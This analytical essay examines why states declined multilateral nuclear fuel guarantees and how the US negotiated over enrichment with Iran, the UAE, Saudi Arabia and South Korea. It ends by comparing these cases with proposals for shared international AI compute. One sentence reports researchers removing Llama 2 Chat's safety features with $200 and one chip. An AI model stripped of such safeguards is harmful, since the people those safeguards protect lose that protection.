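On the day of the 2010 vote, the G77 (2010) again insisted on a right to national fuel programmes, "including enrichment". It asked who would pay for the bank if donations ran out and who would compensate a country for a late delivery. It also objected to a "donor-driven decision". Yet members including India, Kenya, Jordan and Niger voted in favour. A joint statement has to satisfy a group's most determined members, so it does not reliably show how strongly the others feel.

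Peru and Singapore, which had backed the IAEA bank, abstained in the vote on the British guarantee, as did the six states that had abstained on the bank, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011). Britain had told the Board that its scheme was "entirely voluntary" and would not weaken anyone's right to develop nuclear energy. Iran, which had no seat on the Board, called the eligibility conditions discriminatory.

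### Five explanations for the lack of interest

A vote on a fuel reserve is weak evidence of what a country wants, because a government could vote for the reserve and still build an enrichment plant. The speeches, interviews and votes suggest five reasons why so few governments saw assured supply as a substitute for enriching uranium themselves.

Opponents said they **feared losing their Article IV rights**, which fits the votes of countries with no plant to protect. Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela had none but still opposed the Russian reserve. Canada, a close American ally, also wanted to keep its options open. But the 2010 plan expressly preserved members' rights, and the strongest critics still would not vote for it. They may have feared the precedent more than the text, because once a reserve existed, others could argue that nobody needed a new plant. However, Ukraine readily gave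 up the right for a modest reward when it joined the Angarsk centre, which counts against this explanation. The United Arab Emirates has also renounced enrichment, so the right matters much more to some governments than to others.

Customers had reasons to distrust suppliers from the 1970s, including the American halt to new enrichment orders and a cartel of uranium producers, which Goldschmidt (2010) recalls in *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management*. LaMontagne pointed out that a group of suppliers might not help much, because Washington could press the others to join an embargo. Distrust explains why guarantees failed to impress customers, but not why most of them kept buying abroad. Goldschmidt notes that almost all countries without nuclear weapons have relied on the international market, even those that get more than 30% of their electricity from nuclear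 power. If distrust were the main motive for enriching uranium at home, we would expect more of these countries to have built enrichment plants.

**The fuel market already worked.** Lack of fuel had never shut down a power reactor, and the World Nuclear Association lists four major disruptions that the market absorbed, including a fire at an Australian producer's plant and a flood at a large Canadian mine. A share in a foreign plant could leave a small customer worse off. Goldschmidt compared such a share to a marriage, because the customer would depend on one supplier and find it hard to leave. He thought neighbouring countries with new nuclear programmes would do better to set up a joint company to buy fuel from several sellers.

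A working market explains indifference to fuel guarantees well, but it does not explain why states would vote against a reserve that cost them nothing, or why Brazil and Japan built plants when they could buy enrichment abroad. If customers stayed away from the guarantees only because supply was good, a shortage should make them rush to join. They have not done so in the shortage since 2022, but the guarantees would not have given them cheaper fuel.

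**Industry and prestige.** Brazil had the clearest case because it held the world's sixth-largest uranium reserves and hoped eventually to sell enriched uranium abroad. South Africa's ambassador, Leslie Gumbi, raised the issue more generally in a 2009 speech that Yudin reprints. He quoted two authors who asked why a few countries should have the nuclear fuel business to themselves if it was profitable, and why those countries were so keen to keep it if it was not.

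Profit alone is a weak explanation for national enrichment plants. Brazil said its plant would save $10 million to $12 million a year, which is little for a national nuclear programme, and Yudin expected a newcomer's technology to be decades behind established companies'. Prestige is harder to rule out because it can explain almost any uneconomic plant. One test would be to offer a government a visible role in a multinational plant, with management posts and a share of the profits. A government that accepted was probably concerned mainly with prestige and industry, while one that still insisted on controlling the technology at home cared more about something else.

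Some states may have wanted to keep a weapons option. Pakistan and South Africa had both enriched uranium for bombs, and neither voted for any of the three proposals. Argentina and Brazil had run secret enrichment programmes under military governments, and in 2010 both still refused the Additional Protocol. But South Africa had dismantled its bombs before the votes, and Brazil wanted enriched uranium to fuel nuclear submarines. Some American officials told LaMontagne that submarine fuel was Brazil's main motive.

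A government that wants only the option of building a bomb can behave for decades like one that wants reactor fuel. The peaceful record of Germany, Japan and the Netherlands therefore does not show that nobody there valued the option. Secret plants, or enrichment beyond civilian need, are better evidence of a weapons motive than speeches or votes. Thomas Neff, whom LaMontagne cites, considered Iran the only country that had tried to develop weapons under cover of a civilian power programme. If Neff was right, this motive is rare, though it accounts for the most dangerous case.

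These explanations apply to different countries. The working enrichment market best explains why most customers did not care about the proposals. Concern about rights and distrust of suppliers explain the opposition on the Board. Most countries in both groups never built an enrichment plant, so separate evidence is needed to explain why a few did.

### What countries built

Around 2009, many people expected a large expansion of nuclear power. Glaser reported that almost twenty countries without power reactors had announced plans to build one or more by 2020. Of the sixteen he named, only the United Arab Emirates had a power reactor running by the end of 2020. Few countries therefore had to choose between buying foreign fuel and building their own enrichment plant.

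The number of countries with enrichment plants also barely grew. Yudin counted twelve in 2010, and Kristensen and Korda counted fourteen in 2025. The two additions are North Korea, which revealed a centrifuge plant in November 2010, and Argentina, whose programme dates from the 1980s. The reserves did little to keep the number down, because most of their expected customers never built reactors.

Fuel guarantees are hard to judge mainly because the countries that accept them may never have wanted an enrichment plant. Suppose twenty countries accept a guarantee and none of them builds a plant. If eighteen never wanted one, the guarantee changed at most two decisions. A fair test would compare countries that wanted enrichment equally and differed only in the fuel supply they were offered, but there are very few such pairs.

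R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and finds that countries could develop basic centrifuges largely by themselves. Kemp concludes that export controls will become less effective and that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons. If Kemp is right, a black box in a shared plant provides less security than its designers hope, because a determined partner can develop a cruder machine at home. But his cases are all countries that chose to try, so they don't show how many governments are motivated to do so.

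*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes and found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller argued that a civilian programme increases a country's technical ability but also draws attention to any secret weapons work and makes sanctions more damaging, because the country's reactors depend on foreign supply. The Group of 77 complained about this same dependence. Most countries with nuclear energy programmes do not enrich uranium, however, so the comparison cannot show that enrichment plants are equally unlikely to lead to weapons.

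In *Supply to Deny* (2020), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued that nuclear assistance can serve non-proliferation. A supplier that sells reactors and fuel on strict terms gives the customer less reason to develop its own technology or buy from a less careful seller. The 1970s offer some support, because European governments continued with their own plants while American supply was becoming less dependable. But Urenco and Eurodif both existed before the United States stopped taking orders in 1974, so unreliable supply cannot have been the only reason for creating them. The selection problem also remains, since a country content to import fuel is more likely to sign a supply agreement.

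In *Atomic Inducements* (2016), Tristan Volpe made the case for "buying out" nuclear latency in countries that want the technology, by offering their governments something they value in return for giving up enrichment or reprocessing. This partly avoids the selection problem, because suppliers have little reason to make an offer to a country that shows no interest in a plant. But a government may exaggerate its interest to get a better offer. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Volpe argued that a nuclear programme gives a state the most bargaining leverage at an intermediate stage, when the state has built enough to make a convincing threat but not so much that others doubt it will stop.

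## Offers to states that want enrichment: Iran, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

A fair test of assured supply requires governments that wanted to enrich uranium and were offered a way to do without it. Iran, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea come closest to meeting that description. The United States has negotiated with all four and has at some point opposed a national enrichment plant in each, but only the Emirates gave up the option to enrich.

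### Iran's offers of partnership, 2005 to 2010

Iran made several of the early offers itself, and all of them kept enrichment in Iran. In 2005 Hassan Rouhani, then its chief nuclear negotiator, offered to share enrichment technology with other Gulf states. The same year President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the United Nations that Iran was ready for "serious partnership" with other countries in an enrichment programme on its territory. *What exactly is 'shared uranium enrichment' anyway?*, an article in the American foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, recounts both offers. In November 2005 Russia proposed a joint venture that would enrich Iran's uranium in Russia, but Iran restarted its own enrichment work instead.

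In 2005, when Iran had very little enrichment capacity to give up, it proposed limiting itself to 164 centrifuges, a single cascade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025). At 0.75 to 1 SWU per machine a year, that cascade would have needed roughly 30 to 40 years to make enough material for one weapon from natural uranium. It was also too small to fuel a power reactor, so its value to Iran lay in the principle of enriching uranium itself and in the experience its engineers would gain. The United States rejected the proposal, apparently in part because it wanted Iran to have no enrichment at all. By May 2025 Iran had 125 cascades, about two-thirds of them using more advanced centrifuges.

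The American position had softened by 2006, when officials suggested that Iran could resume enrichment after a pause if it answered the IAEA's questions and showed a "credible and coherent economic rationale". Iran proposed an international consortium in 2008, but Western governments showed little interest, mainly because the enrichment would still have taken place in Iran, according to *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

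In 2009 Iran needed fuel enriched to almost 20% for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The United States, Russia and France offered to supply it if Iran first sent abroad 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, most of what it had. Russia would enrich the uranium further and France would turn it into fuel. Iran could have kept its enrichment plant running, and its negotiators at first accepted the idea in principle. The government then insisted on a simultaneous exchange inside Iran, because it did not trust the other countries to deliver the fuel later. The deal fell through, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to almost 20% itself.

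That May, Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to deposit the same 1,200 kg in Turkey. The United States rejected the deal, partly because Iran's stock had grown in the meantime and Iran planned to keep enriching to 20%. Of all the offers to Iran, the swap was closest to a pure fuel guarantee, and it failed because the parties disagreed over who should deliver first. Iranian officials could cite their country's experience with Eurodif as a reason not to hand over the uranium first.

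### Three versions of a Gulf consortium

The 2015 agreement let Iran enrich uranium at home within limits. The United States left it in 2018, and serious talks resumed only in April 2025. The Arms Control Association estimated that by then Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for eight to ten within weeks. Yet Iran already had the fuel it needed. Russia supplied fuel for the Bushehr power station and 20%-enriched fuel for the Tehran reactor, and American and European sanctions had not interrupted either supply.

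President Trump wrote that he would "not allow any enrichment of uranium". Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had ruled out both ending enrichment and any arrangement that left Iran wholly dependent on foreign fuel. A regional consortium seemed to offer a compromise. Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, two members of the Princeton group behind the 2015 proposal for Natanz, had revived the idea in a 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that neighbours who shared a plant could check that it stayed peaceful. By June 2025 three versions of the consortium idea were in circulation.

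| Version | Where enrichment would take place | What Iran would keep | What the partners would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, May 2025 | Iran | Its own plants, limited to low enrichment | Saudi Arabia and the Emirates would receive fuel and keep staff on site, perhaps alongside Americans |
| American, as reported in June 2025 | Other countries, once new plants were ready | Low-level enrichment until then | Build the new plants as a regional consortium |
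| Princeton, June 2025 | Oman | Centrifuge research and manufacture, and pilot cascades | Oman would host the plant, Saudi Arabia would process uranium and help pay, and the Emirates would host the headquarters |

Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi presented the Iranian version to the Americans in Oman on 11 May. It resembled the 2015 Natanz plan and had the same weakness. The partners could have watched the plant, but its capacity would have stayed in Iran.

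The American version is less clear, because Washington gave Iran only preliminary ideas and newspapers described them differently from week to week. Some reported that Iran would have to stop enriching, others that it could continue at home for a time. Responsible Statecraft interprets the reports as describing two stages of one plan, in which Iran would continue enriching at a low level while its partners built plants elsewhere, and stop when those plants opened. A senior Iranian official told the news site Axios that a consortium inside Iran "may warrant consideration", but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

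The Princeton researchers tried to divide the work so that each side could claim to have kept its principle. Kobayashi (2026), in *The Iranian Nuclear Development Issue*, quotes their plan. Iran would design and build the centrifuges and keep running small test cascades at its existing sites. It would ship production machines to Oman, where Iranian technicians could operate them, but the consortium would choose the model. Saudi Arabia would convert uranium into gas for the plant, store the enriched product and turn it back into oxide for fuel. During the transition, Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium to below 5% under IAEA supervision and use it in its own power stations. The researchers wanted the Security Council to approve the agreement and the US Congress to ratify it, so that a later president could not leave as easily as Trump had in 2018.

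Moving the plant to Oman would have changed the breakout calculation far more than adding shareholders at Natanz. If Iran had broken with its partners, it would have immediately lost the production machines and the stored fuel, but it would still have had a centrifuge industry and could have built a hidden plant. Kobayashi reports that researchers at the Washington Institute made a similar objection to consortium plans in general, arguing that the risk of military use remained as long as Iran kept its technology. Kobayashi also doubts the commercial case, because Urenco and Eurodif had plenty of reactors to supply, while the Gulf has few.

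Von Hippel had also suggested, about a decade earlier, putting the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf. If the island were Iranian, Tehran could say it was enriching on its own soil and Washington could say it was not. Negotiators reportedly discussed this idea in 2025, which shows that the dispute had narrowed to the plant's location. They could agree, at least in outline, on partners, inspectors and a cap on enrichment.

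Iran insisted on enriching uranium on its own soil mostly for reasons other than reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association describes a wish for the same treatment as other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, pride in the nuclear industry, and plans for reactors that Iran would fuel itself. It adds that keeping some enrichment would give Iran bargaining power, because Iran could expand it quickly if the United States abandoned another agreement and restored sanctions, a risk that no fuel bank insures against.

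### Iran after the bombing

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to the Reuters summary *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began. According to Kobayashi, Iran had reportedly moved that material beforehand. Britain, France and Germany then restored the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

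Interest in a consortium continued after the plants were lost. In November 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former Iranian foreign minister and vice president, proposed a Middle Eastern nuclear network called MENARA. It would include an enrichment consortium and mutual inspections, and any state in the region that renounced nuclear weapons could join. Zarif did not name the members or say how they would divide the work, and he repeated that Iran would not give up its rights under Article IV. Hardliners dominated Iran's parliament, so he probably could not have won support even for this proposal.

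A second and much larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. According to *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (Higashi 2026), the memorandum provided for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, lifting the American naval blockade and waiving sanctions on Iranian oil. It left the nuclear programme, the remaining sanctions and Iran's frozen assets to a further agreement within 60 days, but the deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement.

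Washington may have relaxed its demand since then. In October Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran had to make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity, which is less than giving it up, although Murphy notes that his exact meaning was unclear. Iran's public position did not soften. On 11 November the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium to another country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Four days later the foreign ministry's spokesman said there had been no recent nuclear talks and that Iran did not intend to suspend or reduce enrichment, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. On 21 November the Indian news site webindia123 carried a report that the negotiations had stalled over the uranium stock.

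By early December the two governments also disagreed about the order of steps. Higashi's diplomatic sources said that the United States wanted to settle everything in "one big shot", including the return of inspectors and the disposal of the highly enriched uranium, while Iran wanted to proceed in phases. On 5 December Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). In an interview that Iranian media quoted the next day, he said that Iran did not trust the United States, but that Washington could earn its trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking smaller steps that would let the two sides discuss them (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

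The dispute over the uranium stock may be easier to settle than the one over enrichment. Iran refuses to export the uranium but could dilute it at home, which would satisfy much of the American demand to get rid of it. Diluting the 440.9 kg to 3.5% with natural uranium would yield about nine tonnes of fuel material, a third of what Bushehr uses in a year. Unless this material was used up or sold, Iran could enrich it again for several weapons if it had working centrifuges, so the argument would return to whether Iran may have them.

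### The Emirates: renunciation with a condition

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the terms that Iran has always refused. The Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on their territory in return for a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. American law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, before companies may sell reactors and certain other nuclear goods abroad. The Emirates also accepted the Additional Protocol, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*.

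The Emirates had no enrichment plant and no reactor at the time. They wanted nuclear electricity quickly and, as a newcomer in a tense region, wanted to look trustworthy. The agreement served both aims. A South Korean-led group built four large reactors at Barakah, and the sale needed American consent because the design contained American technology. The Emirates' gain from the agreement was the reactors, since they could buy fuel on the ordinary market.

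The Emirates lost little commercially by forgoing an enrichment plant. Their four 1,400-megawatt reactors together need about 780,000 SWU a year, as much as five or six standard-size reactors. That is about half the demand that would justify even a small national plant. There is no evidence that the Emirates had planned to build one, so they are a weak example of a state changing its mind.

American officials nonetheless treated the agreement as a model and called it the "gold standard". Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, finds that only two of the 26 American cooperation agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet that standard.

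According to Menton, the Emirates' agreement with the United States permits revision if a neighbour obtains more permissive terms. The clause protected the Emirati government from giving up enrichment while its larger neighbours did not. It also made the Emirati commitment depend on every later American negotiation in the region, above all the one with Saudi Arabia.

### Saudi Arabia: an agreement that leaves enrichment open

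Talks with Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade, largely because Riyadh would accept neither a ban on enrichment nor the Additional Protocol. The Biden administration had considered some form of enrichment as part of a package in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel, according to Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*. The Trump administration then dropped both conditions. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed two days later.

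According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the documents that the administration sent to Congress provide for a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion, starting when the agreement takes effect. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5%. A further study could raise the limit to 20%, and uranium at that level takes far less work to enrich to weapon grade than uranium at 5%. The United States would not share certain data, such as centrifuge designs, and the text does not oblige it to supply a plant.

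Two other terms are known only from press reports and may be in confidential letters that accompany the agreement. Under the first, Americans would build and operate any plant as a black box. Under the second, if the study comes out against a plant, Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before enriching by itself or with another foreign partner. This temporary renunciation would be much like the ten-year promises that LaMontagne proposed.

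Saudi Arabia has less use for enrichment than the other three countries. It has no power reactors, only plans for two, and its one research reactor has no fuel. It hopes to enrich its own uranium for use at home and for export, but the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described mining some of its deposits as "severely uneconomic" in a joint report. Wright himself said there was no near-term reason to bring enrichment to the kingdom, because "They don't even have a nuclear reactor yet".

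The Saudi government has been open about another motive. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible", and two foreign ministers later made similar remarks. This does not prove that Riyadh wants enrichment for weapons, and the Arms Control Association found no evidence of illicit nuclear work. But fuel supply explains very little of the Saudi position. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, from the American advocacy group J Street, reports that the kingdom insisted on keeping its full rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agreeing to the study let the Saudis postpone the enrichment question without giving up their claim to those rights.

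A black-box enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would be a harder test of that arrangement than any so far. Squassoni asks how a Saudi regulator could license a plant, or take responsibility for its safety, without learning about it. IAEA inspectors insist on entering the cascade halls, so they might see more of the plant than the Saudis would.

The type of centrifuge would matter too. Squassoni puts the capacity of the only American-designed centrifuges now in operation at about 350 SWU a year each, so fourteen of them have the capacity to do the separative work for one weapon in a year, starting from natural uranium. The same work would take about 5,000 or more of Iran's oldest centrifuges. A host that seized an American plant would still have to arrange the centrifuges in suitable cascades and learn to run them, but it would need very few.

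American law somewhat favors shared ownership. Squassoni notes that supplying enrichment equipment would trigger a sanctions provision of the Arms Export Control Act unless the plant had multilateral "auspices and management". A Gulf consortium might qualify. The administration could argue that IAEA inspections also make a plant run by Americans for Saudi Arabia multilateral, but such a plant would hardly have multilateral management.

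American officials have described the agreement in ways that are hard to reconcile. Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, said all the enrichment would take place in the United States. The text, as Menton quotes it, sets out "a potential future pathway to cooperation on uranium enrichment" in both countries. Trump may be right in a narrow sense, because the agreement permits cooperation without promising it. Waltz's statement goes further than the text. Squassoni points out that the two sides would not have needed to negotiate special safeguards for sensitive plants if neither expected to build any.

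Those safeguards are narrower than the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could visit sites of American-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. They would apparently gain no new right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere, where a secret centrifuge plant would be. A Saudi programme with another partner after the ten-year wait might also fall outside the safeguards.

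On 23 July, one day after the Saudi agreement was signed, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention the accords, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August without adding the condition, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

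The agreement takes effect unless Congress blocks it within 90 days of continuous session, which would require both chambers to pass a resolution with enough votes to override a veto. Senators from both parties have criticised the agreement, but on 3 December the Arab Gulf States Institute expected it to come into force later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could still obstruct the agreement through legislation, budgets and hearings. The White House still says that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the accords.

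### South Korea: support for a process

South Korea's existing agreement with the United States already allows enrichment to below 20% if a joint high-level commission approves, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington offered political support in 2025. After Trump met President Lee Jae Myung on 29 October, the White House said it backed "the process that will lead to" South Korean civil enrichment and reprocessing. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) calls this support a notable departure from past American policy.

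South Korea has the best commercial case of the four. It operates more than twenty power reactors, makes its own fuel assemblies and sells reactors abroad, as it did at Barakah. That is enough to make a small enrichment plant profitable, though South Korea would still have to get centrifuges. Other states are cautious because it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, which it abandoned under American pressure.

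South Korea accepted the American support and has tried to turn it into permission. On 2 June 2026 the two countries opened formal negotiations on carrying out the summit agreements, which also cover nuclear-powered submarines (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). In July the South Korean news agency Newspim reported that the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were in difficulty and moving much more slowly than expected, and said in its headline that restoring trust was the key. Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state, warned that talk in South Korea of acquiring nuclear weapons could complicate matters (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

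The Saudi agreement gave Seoul a new argument. Four days after it was completed, The Korea Times asked in an editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), why Washington would permit in Saudi Arabia what it withheld from an ally. Park's *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (2026) reports that an American official visiting Seoul in October said the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. That sounds more like an offer to sell South Korea enrichment than to let it enrich uranium itself. Neither government had announced permission for a South Korean plant by early December.

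### Timing, trust or alliance

| | Iran | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant before the main negotiation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Relation to the United States | Adversary | Security partner | Security partner | Treaty ally |
| Power reactors | One | Four | None | More than twenty |
| Position on enriching at home | Insists on it | Gave it up in 2009 | Keeps the option | Wants it |
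| American position in late 2026 | Wants a "meaningful" reduction | Holds to the 2009 terms | Will study it jointly | Supports a process towards it |

Already having a plant does not seem to be the main reason states refuse to give up enrichment. It could explain why the Emirates gave up enrichment and Iran did not, but Saudi Arabia and South Korea had no plant either, and neither would give up the option. Iran insisted on enriching at home when it was offering to stop at one cascade, when it had 125, and after bombing had wrecked its known plants. If the investment in working plants had been the reason, their destruction should have made Iran more flexible. This is not a clean test, since Iran still had its engineers and its uranium, and governments under attack seldom make concessions.

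Timing had a clearer effect on the terms the United States could get. In 2005 it could have had a limit of 164 simple centrifuges in Iran, at least as a starting point for talks. Twenty years later it was negotiating over an Iranian programme that could produce material for a bomb within days.

Distrust explains much of Iran's behaviour, but Iran mainly distrusted Washington's promises on sanctions and security, while Russian fuel kept arriving. This matters for the design of guarantees because a uranium reserve protects a state if its supplier stops delivering, but not if a rival leaves a treaty or drops bombs. The 2009 fuel swap is the exception, because Iran did doubt that the fuel would come. South Korea relies on the United States for its defence and still wants an enrichment plant, so distrust of the supplier cannot be its only reason.

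Whether a state is an American ally explains what Washington allows better than it explains what that state wants. The United States has gone to war over enrichment in Iran while supporting steps towards it in South Korea, and Mintz and Sharp call the two policies contradictory. But friendly relations were not enough in the past. South Korea was an ally throughout the decades when American officials opposed its enrichment, and the Emirates were a partner when they had to renounce theirs. American policy has changed more recently. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to negotiate at least 19 more cooperation agreements by the end of 2028, and Mintz and Sharp suggest that negotiators in a hurry may relax the old position on enrichment. Saudi Arabia also benefited from having Russian and Chinese companies as possible suppliers, and from being willing to wait.

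Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea all complain of unequal treatment. Mousavian told Responsible Statecraft that denying Iran a right which other treaty members have was "a national humiliation". Riyadh insists on the same treaty rights, and the South Korean editorial objected to a double standard. Even the Emirates, which accepted stricter terms, asked for protection against a neighbour getting better ones. These complaints fit the concern over Article IV that governments expressed in the IAEA votes, though here the governments had more at stake than a vote. A government that wanted a weapons option would also complain of unequal treatment, and Iran's 60% enriched uranium and the crown prince's remarks make that motive hard to dismiss for Iran and Saudi Arabia.

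Four cases are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much. Iran differs from the Emirates in its plant, its relations with Washington, its size and its security, so any of these could account for its refusal. The United States was the main counterpart in all four cases, and another supplier might have received different answers. Three of the negotiations are unfinished, and important Saudi terms are secret. None of the four governments faced a simple choice between a national plant and guaranteed fuel, because reactors, sanctions, submarines or recognition of Israel were always part of the bargain. The cases are also not a representative sample, since states that never wanted enrichment had no reason to hold such talks.

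The Emirates could soon provide a cleaner comparison. If the Saudi agreement comes into force, they will be able to ask for the same pathway to enrichment, with their reactors and access to fuel unchanged. Council on Foreign Relations analysts have already asked whether they might seek a similar relaxation. A request would suggest that reliable fuel was never enough to sustain their renunciation of enrichment, and that the renunciation depended on their neighbours accepting the same terms.

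## Proposals for shared international compute

Governments that tried to share enrichment focused on the plant, which is large, expensive and hard to replace. Some researchers want to control advanced AI in the same way, through the computer chips used to produce it. "Compute" is short for computing power, and shared compute means AI chips that several states own, control or use jointly under agreed rules. To train an AI model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, processing vast amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Developers measure a training run by the number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, it takes. The most capable models, called frontier models, have generally needed the largest runs.

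### The comparison with enrichment

The comparison behind these proposals comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Of the three technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms are easy to copy, as are finished models, but the third, compute, depends on chips, which are physical objects. A large training run is easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply chips, and a regulator can count them and calculate what they can do. Very few companies can make them, and some steps in their production have only one supplier. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

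In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of AI models with that of enriched uranium, stage by stage. Making chips corresponds to mining and milling uranium, and training corresponds to enrichment. A training run produces a model below or above some level of capability, just as an enrichment plant produces low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. The match is inexact because chips do the processing, whereas uranium is the material being processed. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. On that reading, the operations in a training run correspond to separative work.

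Sastry and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's intentions are harder to judge. Chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border. Nuclear rules developed over decades and in response to crises, so they are a poor guide to designing rules in advance.

A bigger problem is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. A state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium, and one that owns 3.5% enriched uranium still needs centrifuges to do the last four-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb. Whoever has a model's weights can skip the training, and running the model takes far less compute than training it. Built-in safety features are a weak barrier. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and a single chip to remove them from Llama 2 Chat, whose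 weights Meta had published.

### Who would own the chips, and who could train

Belfield had worked on the comparison with Sastry, and in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) he developed it into a plan for a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. The research organisation Forethought prefers a model based on the satellite operator Intelsat, and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies pool their resources without the United States or China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) mentions "governed compute pools" as part of a wider system of monitored chips.

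| | Belfield | Forethought (2026) | Abecassis and colleagues | Gomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US and allied governments, with companies | Nine founding states, other states and companies | Member states | Unspecified |
| Location of chips | United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | A few core sites in member states | Wherever buyers install them |
| Who may train the largest models | The partnership, eventually perhaps alone | The project, and others with its approval | The partnership and any member | Anyone who keeps verified records |
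| What members receive | Use of the models, perhaps their weights | Profits, votes, use of the models, advanced chips | Guaranteed use of the models, shared research | Advanced chips and pooled compute |
| What members give up | Money and, later, the newest chips | Independent frontier training | Money, computing time and data | Secrecy about large training runs |
| Closest nuclear arrangement | Eurodif | A consortium with an international owner's monopoly | Urenco | Safeguards, with access on a fuel bank's terms |
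| Effect on national capacity | Reduces it outside the United States in the last stage | Limits its use | Adds to it | Adds to it |

Belfield describes an allied partnership in which countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would help the United States pay for a frontier cluster. He expects the costs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives the United States one reason to want partners. The US government would be the main decision-maker, and its allies could object or leave but would have no formal right to decide. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which partners' access depends partly on what they pay. He rates an allied project above a purely national or corporate one on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but last on feasibility.

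Belfield likens the partnership to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Users in member countries could use the model online, or a licensed company or public body in each country could receive the weights and adapt them. A new International AI Agency would watch for copying and dangerous changes, much as the IAEA watches for diversion. The comparison with reactor fuel fits online access reasonably well, but it does not fit sending out weights. A recipient could make the model more dangerous with a few chips, and no inspector can account for copies the way the IAEA accounts for cylinders of uranium.

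At first the partnership would add a cluster to those that already exist. It would reduce other countries' capacity only later, when chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first or exclusively. Companies and governments outside the partnership could still train large models, but only on older chips. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would refuse to supply large quantities of advanced chips to any state that did not accept international safeguards.

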